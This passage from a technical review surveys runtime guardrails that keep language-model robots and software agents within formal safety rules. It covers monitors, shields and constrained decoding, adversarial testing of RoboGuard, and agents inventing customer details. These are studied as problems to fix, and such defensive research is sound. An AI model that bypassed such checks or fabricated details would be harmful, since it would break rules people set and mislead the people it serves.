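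Yang and colleagues tested the module on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Each task had five compatible rules, and the researchers applied between one and five of them. In the four-room test, every rule was about the order of entering rooms, such as "Don't go to kitchen before bathroom". The mobile manipulation test used homes with about 105 objects each and added rules about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. GPT-4 was the planner in every condition. Its prompt included a correct sequence of actions for the task without the rules, so the only difficulty was following the rules.

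| Condition | Four rooms: success | Four rooms: safety | Manipulation: success | Manipulation: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, automatic formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

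With the rules in its prompt, GPT-4 reached every goal but broke a rule in 44% of runs. More precise wording hardly helped, so vague English was not the main problem.

The systems in the last two rows use the same planner, kind of automaton and simulator, and differ only in their formulas. The safety gap between them, 16 points in one test and 6 in the other, is therefore due to translation error. There was no state error because the program read every fact from the simulator, but a robot in a real kitchen would have both kinds of error.

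The faulty formulas lowered the success rate by 22 points and the safety rate by 10. A formula that forbids too much can block a step that the task needs. Adding rules makes this worse, because the program joins all the formulas with "and". If each of five formulas is independently correct 95% of the time, all five are correct for only 77% of tasks.

The translator unexpectedly did worse on the simpler sentences, and Yang and colleagues don't explain why. The four-room rules all had much the same form, so the translator could have repeated one mistake in many of them. With only four rooms, a wrong rule about one room is also likely to block the way to another.

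The 100% safety rate is less informative than GPT-4's 98% rate of reaching the goal even with so many of its actions blocked. The same automaton defines violations and blocks them, so with correct formulas and true facts, only a software bug could have caused a violation.

The team then tried the module on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. They tested two tasks with up to ten rules each and ran every configuration twice. Experts had checked the formulas, and the team assumed no mechanical failures.

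| Method on the Spot robot | Success rate | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies (the model writes a program) | 53% | 55% |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 34% |
| Safety Chip | 98% | 100% |

Prompting alone kept the robot safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules, and in none with more than five. Yang and colleagues also gave the robot three tasks that contradicted its rules. Safety Chip stopped the robot before it did anything unsafe, while under the other two methods the robot attempted the tasks and broke rules.

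GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones would probably follow more rules without help. But a better model would not remove the module's other limitation, which is that it tests whether the automaton has a path to an accepting state, and the robot may be unable to follow that path. For example, if the fish has slipped behind the counter, the automaton still has a path from Waiting to Released, but the robot can't follow it. The robot would break no rule, but it would never get to move the pie.

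### Stepping in while the model is writing

Asking the model again is slow, and it may give the same answer. A program with access to the model's probabilities can rule out the forbidden action instead. Wu, Xiong and colleagues did this in *SELP*, a planner for drones and robot arms presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025.

In one example, a drone must not visit landmark A before landmark B. After writing "Goto", the model gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. The program tries A on the automaton, and no accepting state would be reachable. It therefore sets A's probability to zero and divides the others by the remaining 0.25, which raises B to 0.76 and D to 0.16. The model then draws again. It receives no explanation, but it can't choose A again at that step. The method needs access to all of the model's probabilities, which excludes most commercial models.

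The test had 500 simulated drone tasks and 500 simulated tasks in which an arm moves blocks into boxes, each with one to five rules. The automata for these tasks averaged about 350 states, compared with three for the pie rule. SELP's "safety rate" counts only plans that finish the task and follow the rules, so it corresponds to the safe success rate.

| Method | Drone: safe success | Drone: planning time | Arm: safe success | Arm: planning time |
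|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip with GPT-4 | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
| Exhaustive search of the automaton | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

Constrained decoding added 14.4 points for the drone and 24.0 for the arm. It also made the drone's routes about 8% slower, because the route the model would otherwise have generated was sometimes forbidden. Exhaustive search never returns a plan that breaks the formula, but it often reached its 300-second limit before finishing.

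SELP's lead over Safety Chip is harder to interpret, because its planner is a small model trained on roughly 30,000 example plans for the same kind of task. When Wu and colleagues trained the planner on arm tasks and tested it on the drone, it scored 86.6%, barely ahead of Safety Chip. When they trained it on drone tasks and tested it on the arm, it scored 87.2%, still 14 points ahead. Most of SELP's lead on the drone therefore seems to come from training on the same kind of task.

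Wrong formulas are the likely cause of the 4.8% of SELP's drone plans that broke a rule. The decoder enforces whatever formula it receives, and timeouts can't explain the violations because SELP completed every drone task. To reduce translation errors, SELP generates 200 candidate formulas for each instruction and takes the largest group of equivalent ones, which raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for the drone and from 87.4% to 95.2% for the arm.

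Reasoning models create a different opportunity, because they write out long deliberations before they answer. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, found that such a model may work out a valid plan and then talk itself out of it. Their program checks the plan while the model is still reasoning:

1. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often marks a change of direction, the program pauses it.
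2. In a temporary copy of the session, the same model writes down the plan that its reasoning implies so far.
3. The validator VAL checks that plan.
4. If the plan is valid, the program stops the model and returns the plan. If the plan is executable but unfinished, the model carries on. If an action is impossible, the program adds the error to the model's reasoning. If the same kind of error turns up three times in a row, it tells the model to rethink its approach.

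This method resembles ordinary reprompting, except that the model gets feedback earlier. It doesn't remove any of the model's options. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on 500 PDDL problems in five domains, using DeepSeek reasoning models of three sizes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model size (parameters) | One answer | Reprompting, up to 3 rounds | SafeInferCom | Both |
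|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.4 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| 14 billion | 54.8 | 83.2 | 78.2 | 90.8 |
| 32 billion | 82.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 98.4 |

SafeInferCom alone did about as well as reprompting, but somewhat worse with the mid-sized model. Combining the two worked best at every model size. With the largest model, the combination was also faster than generating a single answer (116 seconds on average instead of 132), because the program stopped the model as soon as it had a valid plan. In 27 of its 32 failed answers in the elevator domain, that model had produced a valid plan and then abandoned it.

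Most "unsafe" plans in this study contain an impossible action, such as lifting a block with another on top, so the study provides little evidence about hazards. Fast Downward, a classical planner, also solved all 500 problems. SafeInferCom is more useful where a checker exists but a ready-made planner does not, as in VirtualHome, where it raised the middle model's success rate from 20% to 69% and the largest model's from 34% to 61%.

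In step 2, the model has to report its own unfinished plan, and its reports matched human readings of the reasoning in only 87.5% of 128 cases. A wrong report can't cause a false acceptance, because the program returns exactly the plan that VAL approved. But in a demonstration with a real arm, a vision-language model derived the starting state from a photograph, and VAL could not have detected an error in that state, such as a misplaced block.

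### Replacing an unsafe plan with a similar safe one

Safety Chip and SELP rely on the language model to find an alternative to an unsafe plan, whereas a synthesis program constructs the alternative itself, treating the rules as fixed and the requested plan as a preference.

Which safe plan is closest to the requested one depends on the changes the program may make. In the bad kitchen plan, the robot moves the pie first and the fish second. If the program can only skip steps, the best safe plan puts the fish in the fridge and leaves the pie on the counter. If it can also reorder steps, it finds the good plan, which is safe and does everything the person asked.

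RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, combines synthesis with automatic rule-writing:

1. Before the robot is in use, people supply general safety rules and a description of the robot.
2. A language model reads these together with the robot's current map and writes temporal logic formulas for the scene. A general rule against blocking emergency exits might become a formula about one particular door.
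3. If the robot's plan conflicts with the formulas, a synthesis program produces a plan that satisfies all of them and departs from the user's wishes as little as possible.

The model in step 2 never receives the user's messages, so a user can't persuade it to drop a rule. The method also addresses the problem that checkers don't test for rules nobody wrote, because people need to state only the general principle. However, the formulas will be wrong if the model misjudges what that principle means in a given room.

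RoboGuard was tested in simulation and on real robots against deliberate attempts to cause harm. It cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to under 3%, without hurting performance on safe plans. Because the 92% was measured under these attempts, it is not comparable with the violation rates in the Safety Chip tests. Since the synthesis step enforces the formulas, the remaining failures probably come from formulas that were wrong or missing.

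RoboGuard's protection depends on the accuracy of its world model, a graph of the places and objects around the robot. If the graph doesn't mark a door as an emergency exit, the language model has no basis for writing a formula about it, and the robot can park in front of the door without breaking any rule.

*Shield synthesis* also accounts for everything the robot's surroundings might do. A shield is a program that sits between a planner and a robot and corrects commands that would break a rule. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, KR 2026) presents a shield for simulated four-legged robots that take spoken-style commands such as "trot slowly and turn left".

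Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each command into a 17-bit code for settings such as gait, speed and turning direction. A 20-bit code describes conditions such as terrain, slope and battery level. The rules are temporal logic formulas over these codes. For example, the speed must be at most 3 (on a scale from 0 to 15) whenever the ground is slippery, and the robot must not gallop on steep slopes.

Before the robot moves, a program models the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. On each turn, the environment can produce any sensor readings within stated limits, and the robot responds with a command. The program works out the situations from which the robot can keep following the rules forever, whatever the environment does. If the starting situation isn't one of them, no shield exists, and the designers find this out before anything can go wrong. Otherwise, the program produces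 a shield, which is a finite machine much like the automata above, with a safe replacement for every forbidden command.

While the robot is moving, the shield looks up its current state, the sensor readings and the proposed command, and passes the command on or replaces it. Safety Chip checks whether some continuation would satisfy the rules, whereas solving the game determines whether the robot can guarantee one. A shielded robot therefore always has a permitted command available, as long as the environment stays within the modelled limits.

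Rodríguez and Sánchez ran four types of robot through 120 scenarios each. A scenario lasted 20 simulated seconds, or 1,000 control steps.

| Source of commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Language model | 560 | 0 |
| Language model that receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, the robots broke a rule about once per scenario. Explanations made the planner more careful, but it was still far from safe. The shield took about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available per step. The published time for Claude's translation, under 4 milliseconds, looks too short for a call to a hosted model. A real robot would therefore probably receive new commands much less often than 50 times a second.

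As with Safety Chip, the zeros follow from the construction, and they apply to commands, not to movement. A shield can order a galloping robot to slow down as soon as the ground turns slippery, but a heavy robot takes time to slow down. Rodríguez and Sánchez list sensor noise and the physics of foot contact among the problems to solve before they use real hardware. They also didn't measure whether the robots accomplished anything. The closest they came was a test with vague or playful commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are", in which the shield eliminated all 123 unsafe events but lowered the average speed by 35%.

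### What blocking does to the task

Blocking an action prevents one violation, but the robot must then find another way to finish the task. In the Safety Chip tests, GPT-4 nearly always found one, though the researchers had ensured that one existed. Most of the evidence on harder cases comes from software agents, which are language models that carry out office tasks by calling tools such as a booking system.

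*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open models on 165 simulated customer service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The checker was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt that included the company's rules. The agent could revise a blocked action, with up to three attempts per turn. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the percentage completed without breaking a rule.

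| Model and setting | Completed, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

In the shop, the checker blocked 94% of the rule-breaking actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed, yet under 1% of tasks ended both complete and safe. Dantas and colleagues treat this as one of the most important results in the field. The models almost never finished a task safely without a checker either, and blocking hardly changed either percentage, so the result does not mean that blocking ruins tasks. However, blocking failed to turn unsafe successes into safe ones.

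One reason is that the 94% applies to single proposals, and one missed proposal is enough to make a whole run unsafe. The checker was also poorly equipped to catch made-up details, because a language model reading the conversation can't reliably identify where a detail came from. A separate audit found made-up customer or order details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs in the shop. A symbolic checker with a record of every earlier result could reliably trace where such details came from.

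The models were also weak at the tasks themselves. Runs in which rejections by the checker were the only setback succeeded 18.7% of the time, not much less than the 21.3% for runs with no rejections or errors. The success rate fell to 7.7% in runs that combined a rejection with an error from the booking or shop software. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since the versions with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from this one study.

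Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, got a very different result on tasks from the same benchmark. Their system, Agent-C, uses formal rules, such as one that requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. While the model is writing an action, the solver Z3 tests whether the action would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a permitted action in its place. The agents then broke no rules at all, and they completed more tasks within the rules than unrestricted agents did:

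| Model | Shop: unrestricted | Shop: Agent-C | Airline: unrestricted | Airline: Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

The gains are large for the weaker models and small for the stronger ones, which broke fewer rules to begin with. These figures leave out tasks that an agent completed by breaking a rule, so they don't show whether the total number of completed tasks rose or fell. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, Agent-C completed fewer tasks within the rules than AgentSpec, which simply rejects actions that break a rule. AgentSpec completed 38.7% within the rules, but it let the agent break rules in about a fifth of tasks.

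The two studies differ in their models, checkers and definitions of a violation, so substituting actions may not be the main reason for the better result. In a smaller but more direct experiment, Kamath and colleagues ran two versions of Agent-C on Qwen3-8B, one that backtracks in the middle of an action and one that rejects the whole action and prompts again. Both versions kept every rule. Backtracking completed 42.1% of shop tasks, compared with 36.5% for prompting again, and 39.3% of airline tasks, compared with 36.7%. It also generated 40% to 54% fewer tokens. How a system replaces a blocked action therefore matters, but in this test it mattered less than having formal rules at all.

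An agent can avoid some dead ends only by planning ahead. A software agent that gets stuck can usually hand the case to a person, but a robot that stops halfway through a task may be in a dangerous position, such as holding a pan of hot oil. SOTERIA (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system for software agents, has the model write a branching plan before it acts. A program verifies that the plan follows the rules and can't get stuck at any step. During execution, a monitor blocks any action that would break a rule, and the agent consults the verified plan to find another way forward.

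Agents using SOTERIA broke no rules across 207 tasks and four models. With SOTERIA, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of shop tasks within the rules, compared with 46.5% without any checker. Three systems that block actions but offer no verified plan managed only 29.8% to 38.6%, so in this setting blocking alone was worse than using no checker. On long computer tasks such as managing files, SOTERIA reduced the share of tasks Opus completed from 30.2% to 18.6%, but raised the share it completed within the rules from 11.6% to 18.6%.

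An airline test with Gemini 3 Flash isolates the effect of the monitor. With a plan but no monitor, the agent completed 62% of tasks, 38% within the rules. With the monitor added, it still completed 62%, all within the rules. He and colleagues wrote the rules with a language model's help, checked them by hand, and corrected or added some while auditing the results. The same rules determine what counts as a violation, so the agent could get a perfect safety score even if a rule were still missing.

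## Tracing the failures that remain to their source

A robot with a sound checker can still fail to carry out an instruction. The formula may be wrong, the camera software may miss an object, the planner may find no workable plan, or the gripper may slip. Each of these problems needs a different repair, and we can't tell from an overall success rate which one to work on.

### Finding the first stage that failed

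Four stages lie between the instruction and the result. *Translation* turns the sentence into a specification. *State acquisition* turns sensor readings into symbolic facts. *Planning*, which here includes any checking and reprompting, turns the specification and the facts into a list of actions, and *execution* turns the actions into movements. A team can trace its failures in three steps:

1. For each failed task, compare every stage's output with the truth: the specification with what the person meant, the symbolic state with the actual scene, the plan with both, and the movements with the plan.
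2. Assign the failure to the earliest stage whose output made success impossible.
3. Run the same tasks again with one stage's output replaced by the correct answer and everything else unchanged, and measure how much the success rate rises. Repeat this for each stage.

Step 2 looks for the earliest stage because one error often causes others. In the earlier example, the software mistook a bag of ice for the fish. Someone who looked only at the plan would blame the planner for forgetting the fish, although the plan was correct for the state the planner received. Kim and colleagues note that such an error can stay hidden until the robot handles the object much later. Counting every failed action separately also exaggerates the later failures. In one robot test described in the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a failed pickup automatically makes the matching put-down a failure too, so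 one weak grasp counts as two failures.

An error that doesn't affect the task doesn't count as the source of a failure. For example, if the symbolic state has the wrong colour for the counter and nothing in the task depends on that colour, the failure has another cause. Deciding what made success impossible takes judgement, so step 3 is a useful test of the result. Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test for translation when they compared automatic and expert-checked formulas.

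### An error budget

Suppose a household robot has the success rates below. They are invented, and each applies only to tasks in which every earlier stage succeeded.

| Stage | Success rate | First failures per 1,000 tasks | Overall success if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 95% | 50 | 94.1% |
| State acquisition | 97% | 29 | 92.2% |
| Planning | 99% | 9 | 90.3% |
| Execution | 98% | 18 | 91.2% |

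Overall success is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98, or 89.4%. A planner that never failed would raise this only to 90.3%. Halving the translation error, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise it to 91.8%.

Better planning gains so little because the checker has already done most of its work. If the planner were right only 80% of the time without a checker, overall success would be 72.2%, so the checker would be adding 17 points. Once it is in place, planning causes 9 of the 106 failures per 1,000 tasks, and no improvement to the planner or the checker can prevent the other 97. (A checker that sometimes accepts wrong plans would add those to the planning failures.)

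Perfecting a stage would prevent slightly fewer failures than that stage causes. Perfect translation would save 50 tasks in 1,000 from a wrong formula, but about 3 of those would fail later, so overall success would rise by 4.7 percentage points. This figure assumes that the rescued tasks are no harder than the rest. Instructions that confuse the translator may also involve cluttered rooms or long plans, which would make the gain smaller. Multiplying rates from different studies therefore gives only a rough estimate, because each study measured its stage on different tasks.

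### A household agent whose errors come before planning

The system in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) finishes gathering facts before it starts to plan, so its failures are fairly easy to trace.

In the first phase, exploration, a vision-language model receives images from the robot's camera and proposes facts, such as that a wineglass is on the kitchen table. It also chooses its next action from a short list that a program supplies: go somewhere, open or close something, look around, or stop. The program records an object's location only if several viewpoints support it or a successful interaction, such as briefly picking the object up, confirms it. The model's general knowledge that wineglasses are usually in kitchens can guide the search but never counts as evidence.

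The second phase uses no images. A language model writes a plan from the recorded facts, the goal and a PDDL description of the actions. Constrained decoding limits the model to actions whose preconditions hold. The program chooses among the remaining plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. It scores an unfinished plan with standard planning formulas that estimate how far the state it reaches is from the goal. The robot then carries out the whole plan without looking again.

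Albinhassan and colleagues ran the system on 200 tasks in the VirtualHome simulator and 134 in ALFWorld, where many tasks require cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. They compared it with the same models acting directly from the camera image, one action at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | VirtualHome: two phases | VirtualHome: direct | ALFWorld: two phases | ALFWorld: direct |
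|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.5 | 5.5 | 90.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5 | 10.0 | 97.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0 | 62.5 | 95.5 | 26.9 |

Google's stronger Gemini 3 Flash, also acting directly, completed 91.0% of the VirtualHome tasks but only 50.8% of those in ALFWorld.

To find out which part of the planning phase mattered, the researchers removed the constraints, the search or both from the 27B version while keeping the facts from the first phase. In ALFWorld, the model completed 15.4% of tasks with neither, 32.3% with constraints alone, 29.2% with search alone and 95.5% with both. Constraints guarantee that each action is possible but not that the plan leads anywhere, while a search without them wastes its time on impossible actions. In VirtualHome, either one was enough, with 98.5% for constraints and 99.0% for search. Plans there never exceeded eight actions, whereas some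 in ALFWorld needed 30. (The three lower ALFWorld percentages fit a total of 130 tasks, not 134, so a few tasks seem to be missing. Counting them as failures would lower each figure by at most a point.)

Of 1,002 runs, 36 still failed, 32 of them in exploration, where the system did not acquire a correct and sufficient state. Averaged over the three model sizes, these exploration failures affected 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. The other four failures, 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks, happened after the system had acquired such a state, when the smallest model's search ran out of time or steps.

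Some of the 32 failures happened because the model missed a small object, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop. In others, the robot searched plausible places until it reached its step limit without finding the target. In both kinds of failure, the symbolic state lacked something the task required, and no planner could have compensated for that.

Translation errors could not occur in this study, however, because a fixed program read the two-phase system's goals from the benchmarks' symbolic annotations rather than from sentences. Physical execution also played little part, because the simulators carry out each action as a single step. The high scores therefore cover only two of the four stages. If the 27B version relied on a translator that was right 95% of the time, its ALFWorld score would fall to about 91%, and wrong goals would cause more failures than everything else combined.

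Tracing failures is harder when a single model perceives, plans and acts. In ALFWorld, 64.9% of direct runs with the smallest Qwen model ended because it kept requesting actions the simulator couldn't carry out, compared with 14.9% with the largest. But the largest model still ran out of steps or stopped too early in 58.2% of runs. These figures describe how the runs ended, but they don't show whether the model had misread the room or planned badly.

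### Goals that the model never lists

Perception is again the weak point in Tan, Wang and colleagues' *NSDL* (2026), but better sensors would not fix it. NSDL plans for teams of robots with different abilities. A vision-language model receives an instruction and one image of the scene. With the help of an object detector, it writes a sketch of the remaining goals, the intended steps and the robot responsible for each. A solver then adds the steps that these logically require, such as opening a cabinet before putting something inside or handing an object from one robot to another, and works out the timing.

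Tan and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for this. On VIKI-L2, an existing benchmark, it correctly planned 1,764 (98.0%) of 1,800 tasks that resembled its training data. On LOCUS-Bench, which the team built to grade separately how hard it is to judge the scene and how hard it is to structure the plan, it correctly planned 289 of 560 tasks (51.6%). Only 180 of these matched the training data in difficulty, and the model got 79% of them right, compared with 38% of the harder ones. Further reinforcement learning raised the total to 316, but the team analysed the failures of the earlier version.

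| Outcome | LOCUS-Bench | VIKI-L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 289 | 1,764 |
| An action was impossible in the actual scene | 109 | 30 |
| The plan ran but missed a goal | 143 | 2 |
| The plan was longer than the reference plan | 18 | 4 |
| The rule checker rejected the plan | 1 | 0 |

The solver's plans nearly always obeyed the formal rules about order and capacity, so a plan-level check could catch almost nothing more. Of the 109 plans with an impossible action, 55 took an object out of a closed cabinet, 24 used objects that weren't there, 29 assigned a stationary robot a job outside its reach, and one left out a required activation step.

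Of the 143 plans that missed a goal, 130 had what Tan and colleagues call a wrong first verdict. Before planning, the model lists the goals it finds in the instruction and the image, and marks each one "skip" if the scene already satisfies it or "active" if a robot still has to act. It may write this list more than once, but the researchers score only the first version. The first verdict is wrong if the model skips a goal that needs action, marks a finished goal as active, or leaves out a needed goal. The solver never reads the list, so it can't correct these mistakes.

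The model got 230 needed goals wrong, and 91% of these errors were omissions, meaning the model never listed the goal. If someone asks for every cup to go in the sink and the model lists only three of the four cups, the solver will produce a plan that moves those three correctly but leaves out the fourth.

Whether the missing cup is a translation error or a state error depends on how the system stores the goal. If the specification says "every cup" and the symbolic state lacks the fourth cup, the error is in the state. NSDL's model writes out the particular goals instead, so the cup is missing from the specification itself. Tan and colleagues classify all such cases as misjudging the state, but another team could reasonably count them as translation errors. Failure shares from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers classify these cases the same way.

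The study also replaced the output of individual stages with ground truth. When the solver received correct sketches, 541 of the 560 plans were correct, and the other 19 failed because of how the researchers had derived the sketches and encoded the actions. This confirms that nearly all the failures arise before the solver. Replacing the object detector's output with the true positions of objects raised accuracy only from 51.1% to 54.1%. The gain came entirely from goals that were already met, where the share of correct verdicts rose from 70.4% to 100%. The number of wrong verdicts on goals that needed action stayed between 226 and 228, since true positions don't help when the model leaves out a relevant object, such as the fourth cup.

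An earlier version of this test gave the model the true positions in wording it had not seen in training. Accuracy fell slightly on LOCUS-Bench, and on unfamiliar kinds of tasks from VIKI-L2 it fell from about 97% to 76%, although every fact was true. With the same facts in the detector's usual wording, accuracy on those VIKI-L2 tasks rose to 100%. When a test replaces a stage with ground truth, the ground truth has to be in the form the next stage expects. Otherwise the result combines the effect of correct facts with the effect of unfamiliar wording.

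A version of the model trained to write whole plans without the solver got only 209 LOCUS-Bench tasks right, 80 fewer. Tan and colleagues traced 54 of those 80 tasks to mistakes the model makes when copying out a plan. These mistakes do no harm when the solver is used, because the system submits the computed schedule directly. The steps and handoffs that the solver adds accounted for the other 26.

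### Facts that are visible but missing from the state

*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied state acquisition more directly. A vision-language model received photographs, an instruction and a correct PDDL description of the actions. It listed the objects and wrote the initial state and the goal, and the planner Fast Downward then searched for a plan. The symbol-matching benchmarks supply a complete list of objects, but here the model had to identify them from the images.

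One of their three test sets has 102 problems with real coloured blocks, which took 12 steps on average to solve. For each problem, a camera on a robot arm took four pictures from different angles, some of them blurred or partly blocked. Another set has 150 household tasks with four to six simulated images each. A single image may not show everything, so the model must recognise the same object from several viewpoints.

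The models' PDDL was always syntactically valid, and giving it to a planner worked much better than asking the same models for a plan. Their main weakness was leaving out true facts, which they did more often than inventing false ones. A block on the table with nothing on top of it needs two facts, ontable(x) and clear(x). The models often wrote only one, so the planner couldn't use the block.

Relations between objects were clearly harder than objects or goals for Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model. They were not harder for OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.2, although it too struggled with complex scenes that it had to piece together from several images. Albinhassan and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both cite this work as showing that relations are the main bottleneck, but that now seems true mostly of weaker models.

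He and colleagues also tried to reduce the omissions by listing every possible relation and asking the model to confirm or deny each, but this did not help. Asking the model to first describe the scene in words helped Qwen but generally not GPT-5.2.

The harm a missing fact does depends on the rule that uses it. Because PDDL tools normally treat an unlisted fact as false, a missing clear(x) makes the checker refuse a plan that would have worked, which is inconvenient but safe. If the missing fact is that a pan is hot, the rule against touching hot objects isn't triggered, and the checker accepts a dangerous plan. Counting the facts a model misses doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

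### What stronger models have improved

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2026, can control a robot directly even though it has no special training for any particular robot. Tests of it indicate which stages get better as models improve.

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) evaluated the model on 55 vision benchmarks and found it strong on tasks that involve identifying objects or reasoning about them. It was weaker at measuring distances and shapes precisely and at tracking a scene consistently over time. Judging a fact like at(fish, fridge) is therefore within its strengths, but judging whether the gripper is two centimetres to the left of the fridge handle is harder.

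In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra steer robot arms in more than 2,000 trials. The model ordered one movement of at most 20 centimetres at a time and received new camera images before each one. It succeeded in 83.5% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a set of tabletop tasks with varied layouts and lighting. It succeeded in 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, which requires two arms, and in 26.9% on the harder RoboDojo.

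The team then designed a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, whose tasks are easy to understand but require the arm to turn and move at the same time or to line up objects exactly. Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts. Because the tasks are easy to understand, most of these failures must come from choosing and controlling the movements rather than from misunderstanding the instructions.

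Zhou and colleagues also replaced the model's depth estimates with ground truth on four difficult tasks. Success rose from 47.5% with ordinary images to 67.5% with an exact depth map. Wrong distances therefore seem to explain some of the failures, but about a third of attempts failed even with perfect depth. With only 40 trials per condition, chance could account for part of the difference. The form of the information mattered here too. A tool that returned the exact position of any point the model asked about gave 60.0%, no better than giving the model the cameras' positions and settings.

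Adding touch data helped more. On five tasks that depend on contact, such as inserting an HDMI plug, success rose from 14% with images alone to 50% when the model also received force readings as text. Success was 30% when the model received pictures from the touch sensors instead.

Together with the planning competition results, in which recent models matched classical planners, these tests suggest that general-purpose models have improved most at recognising objects and working out what to do. None of them measures translation into formal rules, which is the largest source of error.

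### What happens after the plan passes

A checker treats put-in(plug, socket) and put-in(fish, fridge) as the same kind of action, with the same preconditions and effects, although they are very different tasks for a robot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports trials of the model on eight real robots without demonstrations.

| Task | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
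| Folding cloth (one robot) | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching (one robot) | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

A correct symbolic plan for inserting a plug could be two actions long and would pass every check. In the trials by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's overall success rate on real robots was 40%.

The error budget's 98% success rate for execution is therefore realistic only for the easiest tasks. Even 17 successes in 18 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 73% to over 99%, and a task with ten actions reaches 98% only if each action succeeds 99.8% of the time. If execution succeeded in 40% of tasks, overall success would be 36%, and no improvement in translation, perception or planning could raise it above 40%. This comparison slightly understates how reliably the robots move, because GPT-6 Astra also handled perception and planning in those trials.

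One way to separate movement from decision-making is to change what controls the arm. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) distinguishes runs in which the model issues the commands from runs in which it works with a controller trained on robot data. The joint team made a similar comparison on RoboDojo, using a controller called π0.5. GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 15.6% of attempts and the controller alone in 6.9%. When GPT-6 Astra set the intermediate goals and the controller carried them out unsupervised, the success rate was 5.8%, so better decisions did not help without better movements. The rate rose to 25.8% when GPT-6 Astra reviewed the controller's proposed movements four at a time.

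Failures in execution can also become state errors. In one simulated task, GPT-6 Astra had to hang mugs on pegs. A mug's handle overlapped a peg in the camera image, so the model judged that the mug was hanging, but it ended up on the table. A symbolic checker that relied on this judgement would record the mug as on the peg and approve later actions on that basis. Under the team's procedure for tracing failures, the first cause in such a case is the movement, because that mistake happened before the model misread the image.

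In simulation, a robot can often make up for poor movements by trying again. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9%, when it had demonstrations to study beforehand and ten times the usual number of steps. Real robots have fewer chances to retry. Two of three attempts to insert a plug with one arm ended in a collision fault that the model couldn't clear, and a robot hand had to stop when its finger joints reached 62 °C. A robot may also be unable to reach a part it has dropped, and it can't recover liquid it has spilled.

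A plan can also succeed and still do harm along the way, especially if the checker tests only the final state. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a large collection of simulated household activities, the goal for cooking bacon doesn't require the robot to turn off the stove, and burned bacon still counts as cooked. The joint team built a simulated apartment to look for such problems. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened the fridge to put milk away and left the door open for nearly eight minutes while carrying fruit to the table. The door was closed by the end of the run, so a test of the final state would not have detected the problem.

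A temporal rule covers the whole run, but it has to be the right one. The natural formula for "close the fridge after opening it" is

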